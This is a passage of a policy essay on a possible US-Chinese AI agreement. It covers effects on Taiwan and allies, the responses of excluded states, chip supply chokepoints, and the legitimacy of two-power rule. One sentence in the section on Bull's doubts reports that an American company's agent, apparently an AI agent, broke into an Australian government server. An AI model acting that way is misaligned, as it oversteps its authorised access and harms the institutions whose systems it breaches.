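Washington could offer Beijing an explicit trade, cutting arms sales to Taiwan or declaring that it opposes Taiwanese independence in return for Chinese limits on AI. For this to work, Beijing would have to want Taiwan more than it wants unrestricted AI, and it plausibly does. It would also have to trust a promise that Congress or the next president could reverse, which is less likely. Trump would have to care much more about limiting Chinese AI than he has shown so far.

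Nobody has reported an offer to trade US concessions on Taiwan for an agreement on AI. Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) note in *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* that the September summit produced an AI dialogue but no confirmed new concession on Taiwan. Such a trade would be partly self-defeating, because a China that controlled Taiwan could decide whether American laboratories got their chips. It would also be unpopular in the United States, where nearly two-thirds of people say Taiwan's security matters to their own, according to Focus Taiwan's *Two-thirds of Americans say Taiwan's security matters to U.S* (2026).

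American officials might withhold help from Taiwan to keep the AI talks going, even without a bargain with Beijing. They would only have to value the talks and expect Beijing to break them off in anger over that help. Beijing suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taipei, and it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over US weapons sales to Taiwan.

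At Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and, in the same meeting, told Trump to do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The arms package has waited through three summits. But Trump has had stronger reasons than AI to delay it, including the tariff truce and his hope that Xi would put pressure on Iran. He has also been willing to offend Beijing on other matters, such as the November chip rule, which two Chinese ministries opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AI talks are most likely to harm Taiwan by leading the president to quietly hold back US support, but this would be very hard to prove, because a delayed arms sale looks the same whichever talks he wants to protect.

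**Declining importance.** Taiwan would matter less to Washington if enough chip production moved to the United States. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that new American factories can make a real difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, given shortages of workers and water. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, plans to raise billions of dollars for industrial parks in the United States that would house a full supply chain for AI hardware. The parks should strengthen American goodwill for now, but could eventually make it easier for the United States to do without Taiwan.

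Joint control of chips would affect Taiwan more directly. A US-Chinese limit on computing power would probably need a register that tracked chips from TSMC's factories onward. Under MIRI's draft treaty, China could also veto the sale of chipmaking machines to those factories. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept the Taiwanese government as a signatory, so the two powers would set the rules and enforce them on Taiwanese factories without Taiwan's consent. This would amount to joint US-Chinese rule over the island's most important industry.

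Neither government has proposed this, and for now Taiwan coordinates its chip controls with the United States alone. In October 2026, Kung said that shipping restricted AI hardware to China would become a crime, in line with a trade agreement Taiwan had signed with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*.

### What allies might do

Allies that doubt American support can spend more on their own defence. In the Academia Sinica survey, 53.5 percent of Taiwanese supported raising the defence budget to 3 percent of GDP. But Taiwan buys its most advanced weapons from the United States, so a president who holds back arms sales can also slow Taiwan's rearmament. Japan and South Korea have large arms industries and would have more freedom to rearm.

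This fear has already led South Korea to try to build a nuclear weapon. It began a secret programme in the early 1970s, after Nixon withdrew an American division, and gave it up a few years later under American pressure. In recent years, around 70 percent of South Koreans polled by the Asan Institute in Seoul have supported building a South Korean bomb. Taiwan also had a secret programme, which the United States shut down in 1988. Trying again would be far more dangerous for Taiwan than for South Korea, because Beijing has long treated a Taiwanese bomb as grounds for war.

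Other governments might try to improve their relations with Beijing before Washington does. Japan recognised the Communist government in September 1972, more than six years ahead of the United States. Browne recalls that Southeast Asian countries hurried to establish relations with China after Saigon fell in 1975, and he sees something similar today. In a 2026 survey by the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, 52 percent of Southeast Asian officials, scholars and other elites said they would side with China if they had to choose, and 48 percent with the United States.

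Allies could also demand a part in the negotiations. They have some leverage, since Washington and Beijing could not control the supply of chips without Japanese, South Korean and Dutch companies. One model is NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, set up in 1966 after a plan for a joint missile fleet failed. It gave West Germany and other allies a say in nuclear policy while the United States kept control of its weapons. Taiwan could not easily join such a body as a state, but it belongs to the World Trade Organization as a customs territory and to APEC, the Pacific economic group, as "Chinese Taipei". An AI body could admit it on similar terms if Beijing agreed.

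### What could reassure them

Regular consultation would ease part of the fear, because the shocks of the 1970s came from secrecy as well as from the change in policy. Consultation can also improve an agreement. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev provisionally agreed to remove Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe but leave 100 warheads in Asia. Japan had lobbied for years against any deal that left the missiles in Asia, and the 1987 treaty banned them worldwide. Before the September 2026 summit, Japan still had to send an official to Washington to seek a meeting between Takaichi and Trump.

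To reassure Taiwan, the United States could publicly rule out discussing the island in AI talks. This would make an explicit trade more embarrassing, but it wouldn't do much to stop Washington from quietly holding back support for Taiwan to protect the talks. In May, the White House said that Taiwan policy was not up for discussion, and Trump then discussed arms sales anyway. He could make the promise more believable by approving the $14 billion arms package during the AI dialogue. If Beijing continued the dialogue, Taiwan would have good evidence that the two issues were separate, while a walkout would show Washington that continuing the talks required withholding arms from Taiwan.

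The promise would also have to cover chips, because any talks between American and Chinese officials about limiting computing power are also about Taiwanese factories, even if no one mentions Taiwan. Washington could promise not to accept limits on those factories without Taipei's agreement, much as it told Taipei in 1982 that it had not agreed to clear arms sales with Beijing.

### Would a safer world be enough?

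Supporters of a US-Chinese agreement can answer that allies have the most to lose from a war, and so gain from anything that makes one less likely. The crisis of 1954 and 1955, when China threatened small islands near its coast that Taiwan's government held, gives this reply some support. American officials worried about seeming disloyal to Taipei. Yet Iain Henry's *What Allies Want* (2020) finds that most of their other allies urged them to make Taipei withdraw from the islands, because they feared a wider war. Henry's *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* (2022) argues that allies may even praise the abandonment of another ally if they fear escalation more.

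The crisis of the 1950s is a better precedent for an agreement on AI accidents, which Japan would probably welcome, than for one that weakens Taiwan's own defence. Taipei evacuated some of the small islands in February 1955, but by then the United States had signed a treaty to defend Taiwan itself. Today Beijing wants the main island, and Japan's nearest inhabited island is about 110 kilometres from it.

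A rough calculation, with invented numbers, shows what the reply has to assume. Let *w* be the chance that China attacks Taiwan in the next decade and *a* the chance that the United States stays out if it does. The chance that Taiwan has to fight alone is then

*w* × *a*

If *w* is 10 percent and *a* is 40 percent, their product is 4 percent. If an AI agreement improved relations enough to reduce *w* to 6 percent, Taiwan would be better off as long as *a* stayed below about 67 percent. It could therefore accept a considerable loss of American support in exchange for the lower risk of war.

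But the two chances affect each other. An attack becomes more attractive to Beijing if it sees that the United States is less likely to fight. If *a* rises to 60 percent and pushes *w* up to 12 percent, the chance that Taiwan fights alone reaches 7.2 percent, almost double what it was. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that Taiwan accepts Beijing's terms without a war because it expects no help. A channel for warning of AI accidents reduces *w* and has no obvious effect on *a*. Holding back weapons to keep that channel open would raise *a* and could push *w* back up.

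## How other excluded states would respond

Taiwan and America's treaty allies rely on American protection, which limits how far they can resist a deal between Washington and Beijing. Other excluded states have more freedom to choose their response. They could accept the rules, evade them, bargain for concessions, build an alternative, or withhold something the two powers need. Many would combine these responses. In the summer of 2026 Kazakhstan joined an American-led AI group and, three weeks later, helped to found a Chinese-led one.

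### Five responses

The United States and China have not yet made joint AI rules for other countries, so the best evidence is how those countries have responded to each power's separate policies.

A country is most likely to accept outside rules if it has no frontier developer and needs chips from whoever makes the rules. Malaysia, for example, hosts many data centres, and American officials suspected smugglers of moving chips through it to China. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips, which in effect puts the US restriction into Malaysian law.

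Bargaining suits countries that have something to sell. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. A year later the US government backed a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates got good terms partly because they could have bought from China instead. If the United States and China set terms together, buyers would lose that alternative, so even mild joint rules would weaken many countries.

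Evasion is easiest when goods are small or can be copied. Since 2022 Russian importers have bought sanctioned Western chips through traders in third countries, and Russia's T-Bank built an AI model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Countries can also switch suppliers. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* suggests that more of them may turn to China's cheaper and more open models if Washington makes them pick sides. A joint ban on publishing powerful models would remove this option for future models.

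Building an alternative takes money, expertise and time. Capri (2026) argues in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that neither great power will put safety first, so European countries, Australia, Canada and Japan should build their own safety institutions. One model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member governments fund jointly. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty, is an early example. Capri concedes that most of these countries run their critical infrastructure on American technology. They could develop common tests and rules fairly soon, but they would need far more chips to train rival models.

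Withholding a product works only if it is hard to replace and the country can survive lost sales and retaliation. The Dutch government has kept the most advanced chipmaking machines from China since 2019, though under American pressure. In September 2025 it also issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

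### What the two powers would need from others

A joint limit on computing power would depend on tracking AI chips and the machines that make them, and both pass through many other countries.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits on advanced chips. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, writes that a government could use these machines to cut any country off from such chips. The machines also need regular servicing, so the Dutch could slow down factories that already have them. A threat to do so would hurt the United States more than China, which has none of the machines in commercial use. But ASML makes the machines' light sources in California, so Washington could also stop the company's sales.

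South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors at high speed. The American company Micron also makes it, but could not quickly replace both. Memory sales could help check a chip register. Each H100 uses five stacks, so someone secretly building 10,000 H100s would need 50,000 stacks, and South Korean sales records might show where these went. Both South Korean companies also have large factories in China, which gives Beijing a way to retaliate.

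Japan supplies many of the silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use, as well as the machines that apply the chemicals. In 2019 it restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Withholding a product may therefore reduce a country's leverage the next time. China also depends on foreign suppliers. It is the largest source of raw silicon, but Liu reports that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 percent of the silicon it uses.

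The Gulf states have energy, land and money for data centres. Their leverage is weaker, because companies can build elsewhere and the centres are useless without foreign chips. But once the chips are in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, foreign inspectors need the local government's permission to see them.

The United States already claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, so it could probably defeat a simple boycott by one supplier. Enforcing a limit on computing power is harder. American law can forbid a Dutch company from selling a machine, but it can't make Dutch customs officers search containers or South Korean prosecutors pursue smugglers. For years, officials in these countries would have to refuse export licences, report sales, check shipments and admit inspectors.

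The United States has started to organise some of this work through Pax Silica, the American-led group that Kazakhstan joined, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the EU and the Netherlands. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to record the origin of shipments, beginning with Panama's ports and customs. The plan is meant to speed up trade, but similar records could help enforce a limit on chips.

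China is not a member of Pax Silica, so its government would have to either trust an American-led group to enforce the rules or help build another group. If the countries enforcing the rules demanded a vote on them in return, the arrangement would become less like a condominium, in which two powers rule jointly, and more like a concert of several powers.

### Europe

The day after the September 2026 summit in Washington, the economist Alicia García Herrero wrote that the rest of the world, "Europe included, is not part of the conversation". Her opinion article, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), predicts that the United States and China will manage AI incidents between themselves while each leads its own club of countries, leaving the EU to regulate products that Europe does not make.

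European leaders want restraint. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed slower AI development on 16 September, and eight EU countries backed a call at the UN General Assembly for control of frontier models. García Herrero says the summit ignored them. The EU's AI Act already provides for model evaluation and incident reporting, which an agreement between the United States and China would also need. However, the EU has delayed some of the act's other duties by 16 months.

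García Herrero is right that Europe has no seat, but she underrates its leverage by leaving out ASML. However, the Dutch government, not the Commission, decides whether ASML gets an export licence, so a joint European threat would require the Netherlands to risk its most valuable company for the benefit of the whole EU.

Both powers are courting the EU. It joined Pax Silica in June, and China has since invited the Commission to join its new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. No EU country had joined WAICO by then. Взгляд's *Китай пригласил Евросоюз в созданную с Россией организацию по ИИ* (2026) adds that Washington threatened in August to expel countries from its coalition if they worked with China on AI. If that Russian report is accurate,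 accepting Beijing's invitation could lead to expulsion. The EU will probably bargain with both powers for as long as they compete for it.

### India

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls India, South Korea and Singapore "technological swing states", meaning states with both technical ability and freedom to manoeuvre. They delay commitments, side with different powers on different issues, and act as go-betweens on rules. In February 2026, India joined Pax Silica and hosted an AI summit whose closing declaration both the United States and China endorsed.

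Tran argues that when great powers can't verify each other's promises, a capable third country can gain influence by certifying them. Excluded states could therefore play a useful role as inspectors in a two-power agreement. India would be a difficult choice because of its border dispute with China, but Singapore might be easier for both sides to accept.

India would probably oppose an agreement that stopped it from training large models while American and Chinese companies kept theirs. It stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for similar reasons, and in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted it from their ban on civilian nuclear sales to countries outside the treaty. Indian officials therefore have some reason to expect that holding out can win better terms. But India buys most of its AI chips from American companies, so it would be easier to pressure over AI than it was over nuclear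 weapons.

### Russia and the Shenzhen meeting

President Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. Their declaration said nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, UN reform, larger fuel supplies and respect for officials' immunity in international courts. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no commitment on AI among these points.

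Putin told reporters that the three leaders had discussed AI and that it creates both opportunities and threats, according to *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Fakti.bg's *Putin Calls Meeting with Trump and Xi Productive and Makes Important Admission* reports that he also said the meeting's decisions were not binding and the three had not agreed to meet regularly. Trump said he had discussed AI guardrails with Xi. So Russia discussed AI with the other two but apparently has no part in any guardrails they agree on.

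Putin wants Russia to develop its own models. On 26 November he warned that foreigners might press a "button" and make everything stop working, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. He also said that blocking technologies was impossible. A government with this view would probably evade limits on chips and models, and Russia already has experience evading sanctions.

Russia could also veto any attempt to make the two countries' rules binding everywhere through the UN Security Council. In 2004 the council ordered all countries to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups, and Washington and Beijing could seek a similar resolution on dangerous AI models. Britain and France also have vetoes, so the resolution would require agreement among five powers.

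### Forums open to other states

All 193 UN member states had a seat at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and received evidence on AI's effects and risks from a separate UN scientific panel. Ten days later, Xi Jinping announced the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, a year after China had proposed it. The 29 original signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos, and the number has since reached 38, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

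| | UN Global Dialogue | UN scientific panel | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | All UN members, with companies and other groups | 40 experts from all UN regions | Countries that sign its agreement |
| What can it do? | Hold discussions | Publish reports, without policy recommendations | Share technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint projects |
| American attitude | Took part through working-level officials | Voted against the appointment of its members | Has not joined |
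| Chinese attitude | Supports a central role for the UN | Voted for the appointment | Founder and host |

None of these bodies can limit what an American or Chinese company builds. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year term. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* notes that the Trump administration has rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. The administration's delegate in Geneva spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

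China's support for wider forums also serves its interests. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Beijing can publicly agree with him while negotiating privately with Washington. WAICO also gives Chinese companies a way to reach customers in poorer countries. Those countries may still find an organisation that offers training and technology more useful than a UN meeting that offers neither.

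### Resistance or relief

Many governments would welcome limits on American and Chinese AI because they face its dangers but have no control over the companies that build it. Von der Leyen's statement suggests that some European leaders would support a slowdown even if they had not negotiated it.

Tanner and colleagues report that the consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. In Shenzhen, Xi and other Asian leaders wanted AI to be shared fairly as well as regulated, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). These governments would probably object to a safety agreement that made it harder for them to get chips or open models.

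Other states' responses would depend largely on whom the rules restrained. If the United States and China required only their own laboratories to slow down, most other countries would become safer and give up little. Some would also gain commercially, because a French or Indian company could use the slowdown to catch up. But a lasting limit would soon have to cover those companies too.

Excluded states would have to decide whether to enforce a rule that held back their own companies. The Netherlands and South Korea might agree in return for a vote on the limit and guaranteed access to the best existing models. Without such concessions, they could stay in the system but weaken it by granting doubtful export licences or inspecting few shipments, which would be much harder to punish than open refusal.

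## Whether two states may make rules for everyone

Other countries may obey AI rules made in Washington and Beijing because they need chips or fear sanctions, but their obedience would not show that the two governments had any right to make the rules. The argument that they have no such right is short:

1. Those whom a rule binds should have a say in making it.
2. A US-Chinese regime for AI would bind countries that had no say.
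3. The United States and China would therefore have no right to impose it.

The second premise, that the two states would be making rules for other countries, does not hold for anything they have agreed so far. The incident channel and the promise on nuclear weapons bind only the two governments, and a cap on their own companies would not bind other countries either. The premise does hold for MIRI's draft treaty, under which members could act against countries that refuse to join, and it would hold for any cap that the two powers later enforced on others.

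The first premise is harder to state precisely, because "a say" need not mean an equal vote. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) discusses a difficulty for the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who has to call the result illegitimate when countries with very different stakes in a rule have equal votes on it. Unequal stakes are less of a problem in an association that countries may join or refuse, because each can judge whether the terms suit it. The United States and China have more money at stake in AI than Kenya does, but Kenyans would have just as much to lose from an engineered pandemic. A two-power regime would give Kenya no vote, and if the two powers enforced it everywhere, Kenya could not refuse it either.

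### The law on third states

The UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members, so Tonga and the United States are equal in law. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main treaty about treaties, describes free consent as a universally recognised principle. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state (one outside the treaty) without its consent (United Nations, 1980). Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intended this and it expressly accepts in writing.

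The legal commentary *Article 34* traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, but says it isn't absolute. A later convention applies a similar rule to treaties with international organisations. Its drafters argued mostly about the rule's consequences and exceptions, and little about the principle itself, according to *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025).

A treaty between the United States and China therefore could not oblige Brazil to do anything, but the two governments could get much the same result by other means.

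The United States and China could write the treaty first and persuade Brazil to join later. Brazil's signature would satisfy the law even if Brazilians had no part in the drafting. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty that a state signs under an unlawful threat of force. The governments that negotiated the convention condemned economic pressure in a separate declaration, but did not make it a ground for voiding a treaty. If Brazil joined to keep its supply of chips, its consent would probably be valid.

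The United States and China could also go to the UN Security Council, whose decisions every UN member promises to carry out. In 2004, the council's fifteen members adopted Resolution 1540, which required every UN member to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups. India warned at the time against letting the council act as a legislature. Countries had consented to such orders only by joining the UN, in many cases decades earlier. Washington and Beijing would also need seven more votes, so the rules would not come from the two powers alone.

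The United States and China can control supply without other countries' consent. If both refuse to export chips to any country that trains large models, Brazil acquires no new legal duty, so Article 34 does not apply. World Trade Organization rules restrict export bans but make an exception for security, which governments tend to interpret broadly. The law on third states protects Brazil from new obligations much better than from this kind of pressure.

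### Inequality that other states accept

The Charter also departs from equality by giving five countries permanent seats and vetoes. *Great Powers in World Politics* recounts that many delegates to the San Francisco conference of 1945 disliked naming a small group of permanent members, and that the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, led an attempt to limit the veto. The American senator Tom Connally told the objectors that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but that they could also say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy. The smaller states gave way because the alternative was no organisation.

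*Great powers and outlaw states* (Simpson, 2004) describes how a legal order based on sovereign equality has made room for great powers since the early nineteenth century, which Simpson calls legalised hegemony. *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* defines the term: an elite of powerful states treat one another roughly as equals, minor powers recognise their superior status as a political fact, and certain constitutional privileges, rights and duties follow from it. The Security Council fits this definition well. MIRI's Executive Council would have the privileges, but would still lack minor powers' recognition of its members' superior status.

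Recognition is worth more when states give it freely. Simpson cites the German jurist Heinrich Triepel, who wrote in 1938 that hegemony exists once a feeling of oppression has turned into "joyful subordination". A powerful government can easily believe that its neighbours feel this way when they do not.

In *Hegemony in International Society* (2011), Ian Clark distinguishes primacy, having the most power, from hegemony, leadership that other states accept along with its special rights and duties. According to E-IR, he starts from Bull's point that great powers shape international society but also owe their status to it. By Clark's distinction, the United States and China have primacy in AI but not joint hegemony. Other countries would find it hard to grant them that position while China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, publicly disclaims it. Friedmann adds in *Towards a Genealogy of Great Powers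 and Responsibility* (2014) that the principles of the liberal international order leave little room for great powers to hold authority over others.

### A right to rule without universal consent

Acceptance by other states is evidence of legitimacy, but people can accept a ruler who has no right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that a global institution has that right only if it is justified in making rules and penalising those who break them. The people subject to the rules must also have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that don't depend on liking each rule.

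Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as the standard. A government that violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Consent may also be hollow, since a weak democracy can hardly afford to stay out of the World Trade Organization. But they don't think global democracy is possible either. They propose a middle position with several conditions, which a council run by Washington and Beijing would meet unevenly:

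| Condition | A US-Chinese council with power over other states |
|---|---|
| Continuing consent of democracies that respect rights | Missing at the start, since only one founder is a democracy |
| No persistent violation of basic human rights | Uncertain, because monitoring computers and researchers could help governments to repress people |
| Benefits that no feasible alternative could match | Possibly very large, if the danger is real and no wider body can act |
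| Conduct that matches its stated rules and goals | Doubtful if the two exempted their friends |
| Enough openness for outsiders to judge and challenge it | Weak, since the council would guard technical and military secrets |

As an example of exempting friends, Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's research showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI council might be similarly lenient towards a Gulf state that bought American chips or a Central Asian one that bought Chinese models.

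Three of the conditions (respect for rights, comparative benefit and consistent conduct) strengthen an institution's claim the more fully it meets them. Buchanan and Keohane would tolerate a failure on one or two of these if the world without the institution were bad enough, no acceptable alternative existed, and the institution were able and willing to correct itself. Defenders of two-power rule can find their best argument within the theory in this exception. The last requirement is the hardest to satisfy, because no higher authority could insist that either government make corrections.

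### Bull's doubts about the superpowers

In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull argued that great powers can manage world affairs only while enough other states accept them in that role. He thought that to keep this acceptance, they should avoid spelling out their special status in full, avoid conspicuously disorderly acts, satisfy some demands for just change, and bring in secondary powers as partners. In "The Great Irresponsibles?" (1980), he concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union were unfit for this role.

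Hoffmann (1986), in *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations*, summarises the reasons. Americans tended to try to convert others to their own vision. Both superpowers instinctively believed that good intentions made their superior power unthreatening. Neither depended enough on the world economy, and both were self-absorbed in the way of very large societies.

Several of these faults remain. Smaller countries would have to trust China's good intentions to accept its promise never to seek hegemony, and America's to accept its arguments for keeping the lead. When Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals in 2026, citizens of allied countries lost access too. Both governments have also let tariffs and soybeans displace AI at their summits, which looks self-absorbed.

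The United States and China depend more on other countries than the superpowers did in 1980, which gives them more reason to consider others' interests. The Soviet Union traded relatively little with the West, whereas American and Chinese companies both need Taiwanese factories and other foreign suppliers. But both governments are trying hard to reduce that dependence, and if they succeed they will have less reason to take others into account.

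Both states have a poor record on preventing disorder. An American company's agent broke into an Australian government server, and China has rejected a 2016 international ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Each has recruited partners for AI, the United States through Pax Silica and China through WAICO, but these groups are rivals, so neither gives the two states any joint standing. China would also have to change its position on enforcement. *Rising Powers Responsibility and International Society* lists China, Brazil and India among the rising powers that object to coercion between states, and a ban on other countries' models might require a good deal of it.

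### Emergency and results

Defenders of joint rule can argue that catastrophe may come before 193 governments could agree on rules. This argument justifies rule by two states only if the danger is grave and close, wider consultation would be too slow, and their rule ends when the emergency does.

The need for speed does not by itself explain why only two states should decide. The fifteen members of the Security Council ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Scher and colleagues also think their treaty might have to last for decades, which would leave ample time to consult other countries, such as Brazil. An emergency could justify a brief freeze on dangerous training, but the case for excluding other countries would weaken every month, and the two governments would be judging for themselves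 whether the emergency continued.

Rule-making by two states can be defended by its results even when there is no emergency. *From Moral to Political Responsibility in a Globalized Age* argues that government is concerned first with managing problems effectively and second with wielding power legitimately. People who die in a preventable disaster gain nothing from having had a vote. This is a serious point, but legitimacy is still necessary even if effectiveness comes first, and an effective regime run by many countries would still be better than one run by two.

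Defenders therefore have to show that rule by two powers works better than the realistic alternatives, including restraint that binds only those two. Hoffmann (1987), in *Superpower Ethics*, thought that the rules the United States and the Soviet Union followed towards each other had preserved order, and those rules did not require them to govern anyone else jointly. It would also be hard to prove that joint rule had prevented a disaster. If ten years passed without one, Washington and Beijing could credit their ban on certain models, but India could reply that those models had never been dangerous.

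### Special duties and temporary rule

American and Chinese companies build most of the AI systems that cause concern, so their governments plausibly have a special duty to control those systems. *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility* breaks such claims down into who is responsible, to whom, for what and why. Here the two governments would owe the duty to everyone their companies endanger, because the governments allowed the danger to arise.

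The two states' special duty does not give them authority over others. If a factory poisons a river, its owner has to stop and perhaps pay for the damage, but he doesn't gain the right to license other factories upstream. If anything, the people downstream should have some power over him. The duty supports limits on American and Chinese laboratories, which would be bilateral arms control, but not a ban on Indian ones.

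A related defence is that the two states must act because only they can. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. According to Hoffmann, Bull thought the need to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons must sometimes override demands for justice, but he also blamed the superpowers' own arms race for encouraging other states to want them. His view suggests that the United States and China should first limit their own race in AI.

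Supporters of two-power rule can also promise that it will be temporary and later open to all. The Atlantic Charter is an encouraging precedent, although it was only a statement of aims and its two drafters did not force it on anyone. Roosevelt and Churchill drew up its principles for the postwar world in August 1941 and never formally signed them. Twenty-six governments endorsed the principles the following January, and they influenced the UN Charter, which fifty countries negotiated in 1945.

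Privileges that carry real power have lasted longer. The Security Council still has the five permanent members of 1945. In 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises the same five states as nuclear powers, extended it indefinitely. In both cases many governments preferred an unequal arrangement to none. Anyone who promises that US-Chinese rule will be temporary therefore has to say what would end it if both states wanted to continue.

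### A forbidden model

Suppose two states can prevent a catastrophe only by forbidding a third state from training a new AI model. The third state has tested its design and believes the model is safe. The two states also apply the ban to themselves, so the case is as favourable to them as possible.

Let *p* be the chance that the model causes the catastrophe, *L* the loss to everyone else, and *b* the benefit that the third state gives up. Looking only at results, the ban is worthwhile if

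*pL* > *b*

With invented values of 10,000 for *L* and 20 for *b*, this holds once *p* exceeds 0.2 percent:

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss to others | Does the ban prevent more harm than it does? |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 9,000 | Yes, by a very large margin |
| 5 percent | 500 | Yes |
| 0.01 percent | 1 | No |

If independent scientists accept evidence that training a model has a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the third state's consent hardly matters. It has no more right to train the model than a tenant has to light a fire in a building full of gas, however sure he is that the gas has cleared. But any state able to stop the training would have the right to do so, whether or not it was a great power, and that right would not extend to writing general rules for computing.

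At 5 percent the ban still looks worthwhile, but the third state bears a burden for everyone else's benefit and may well be right about its model, so fairness would require the two states to pay it at least 20. If they refused to pay that to avoid an expected loss of 500, others would have reason to doubt that they believed their own estimate. At 0.01 percent they should not impose a ban. They could offer to pay the third state to refrain, but it would be free to decline.

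Compensation can't settle whose estimate of the danger is correct. If the ban also rids the two states of a competitor, and that is worth 30 to them, they could pay the full 20 and come out ahead even if *p* were zero. Somebody without a stake in the market therefore has to examine the evidence. Money is also a poor substitute for some of what the third state loses, such as engineers who know how to build such models. Access to an equally capable model that outsiders had found safe might replace more of what the state loses.

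### Objections to this pair

Neither population has voted on joint rule. American voters could punish a president who agreed to it, and the Senate could reject a treaty, while Chinese citizens can't remove their leaders in an election. Buchanan and Keohane observe that even in a democracy, the link between voters and officials weakens with each step of delegation. An AI inspector answering to a joint council would be several steps away from voters.

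China's political system raises a further problem. If governments that violate rights can't confer legitimacy, the regime would begin with the consent of only one democracy, leaving out India, Japan, Brazil and all of Europe. China's government could answer that it governs about a sixth of humanity and that any agreement without it would fail. That is a strong reason to include China in negotiations, but it does little to justify giving its government authority over people in other countries. Monitoring is also a practical concern, because in an authoritarian state the interviews with AI researchers that Scher and colleagues propose could turn into surveillance of anyone whose skills or opinions the government distrusts.

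Both governments would rely on a few companies, including OpenAI and Alibaba, to explain which models are dangerous, and those companies would profit from rules that kept out new competitors. A limit they had advised on could, for example, force a Nigerian start-up to close.

The two countries would have a similar interest in preserving their lead. A cap that stopped everyone at today's level would leave the United States and China with the best models and most of the chips, and each would depend on the other to keep it that way. This doesn't prove that a cap would be a pretext, but other governments should look at what the two would give up, including whether they would limit their own use of the powerful models they already have.

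### Designs that would meet part of the objection

An expiry date would help if the rule lapsed unless other states renewed it. Buchanan and Keohane mention that states might periodically reaffirm the treaty behind an institution. An AI limit could come up for renewal every three years and require the support of a majority of all members, including a majority of those without frontier developers. Members might still keep an unequal arrangement, as parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, but each renewal would give them a chance to bargain.

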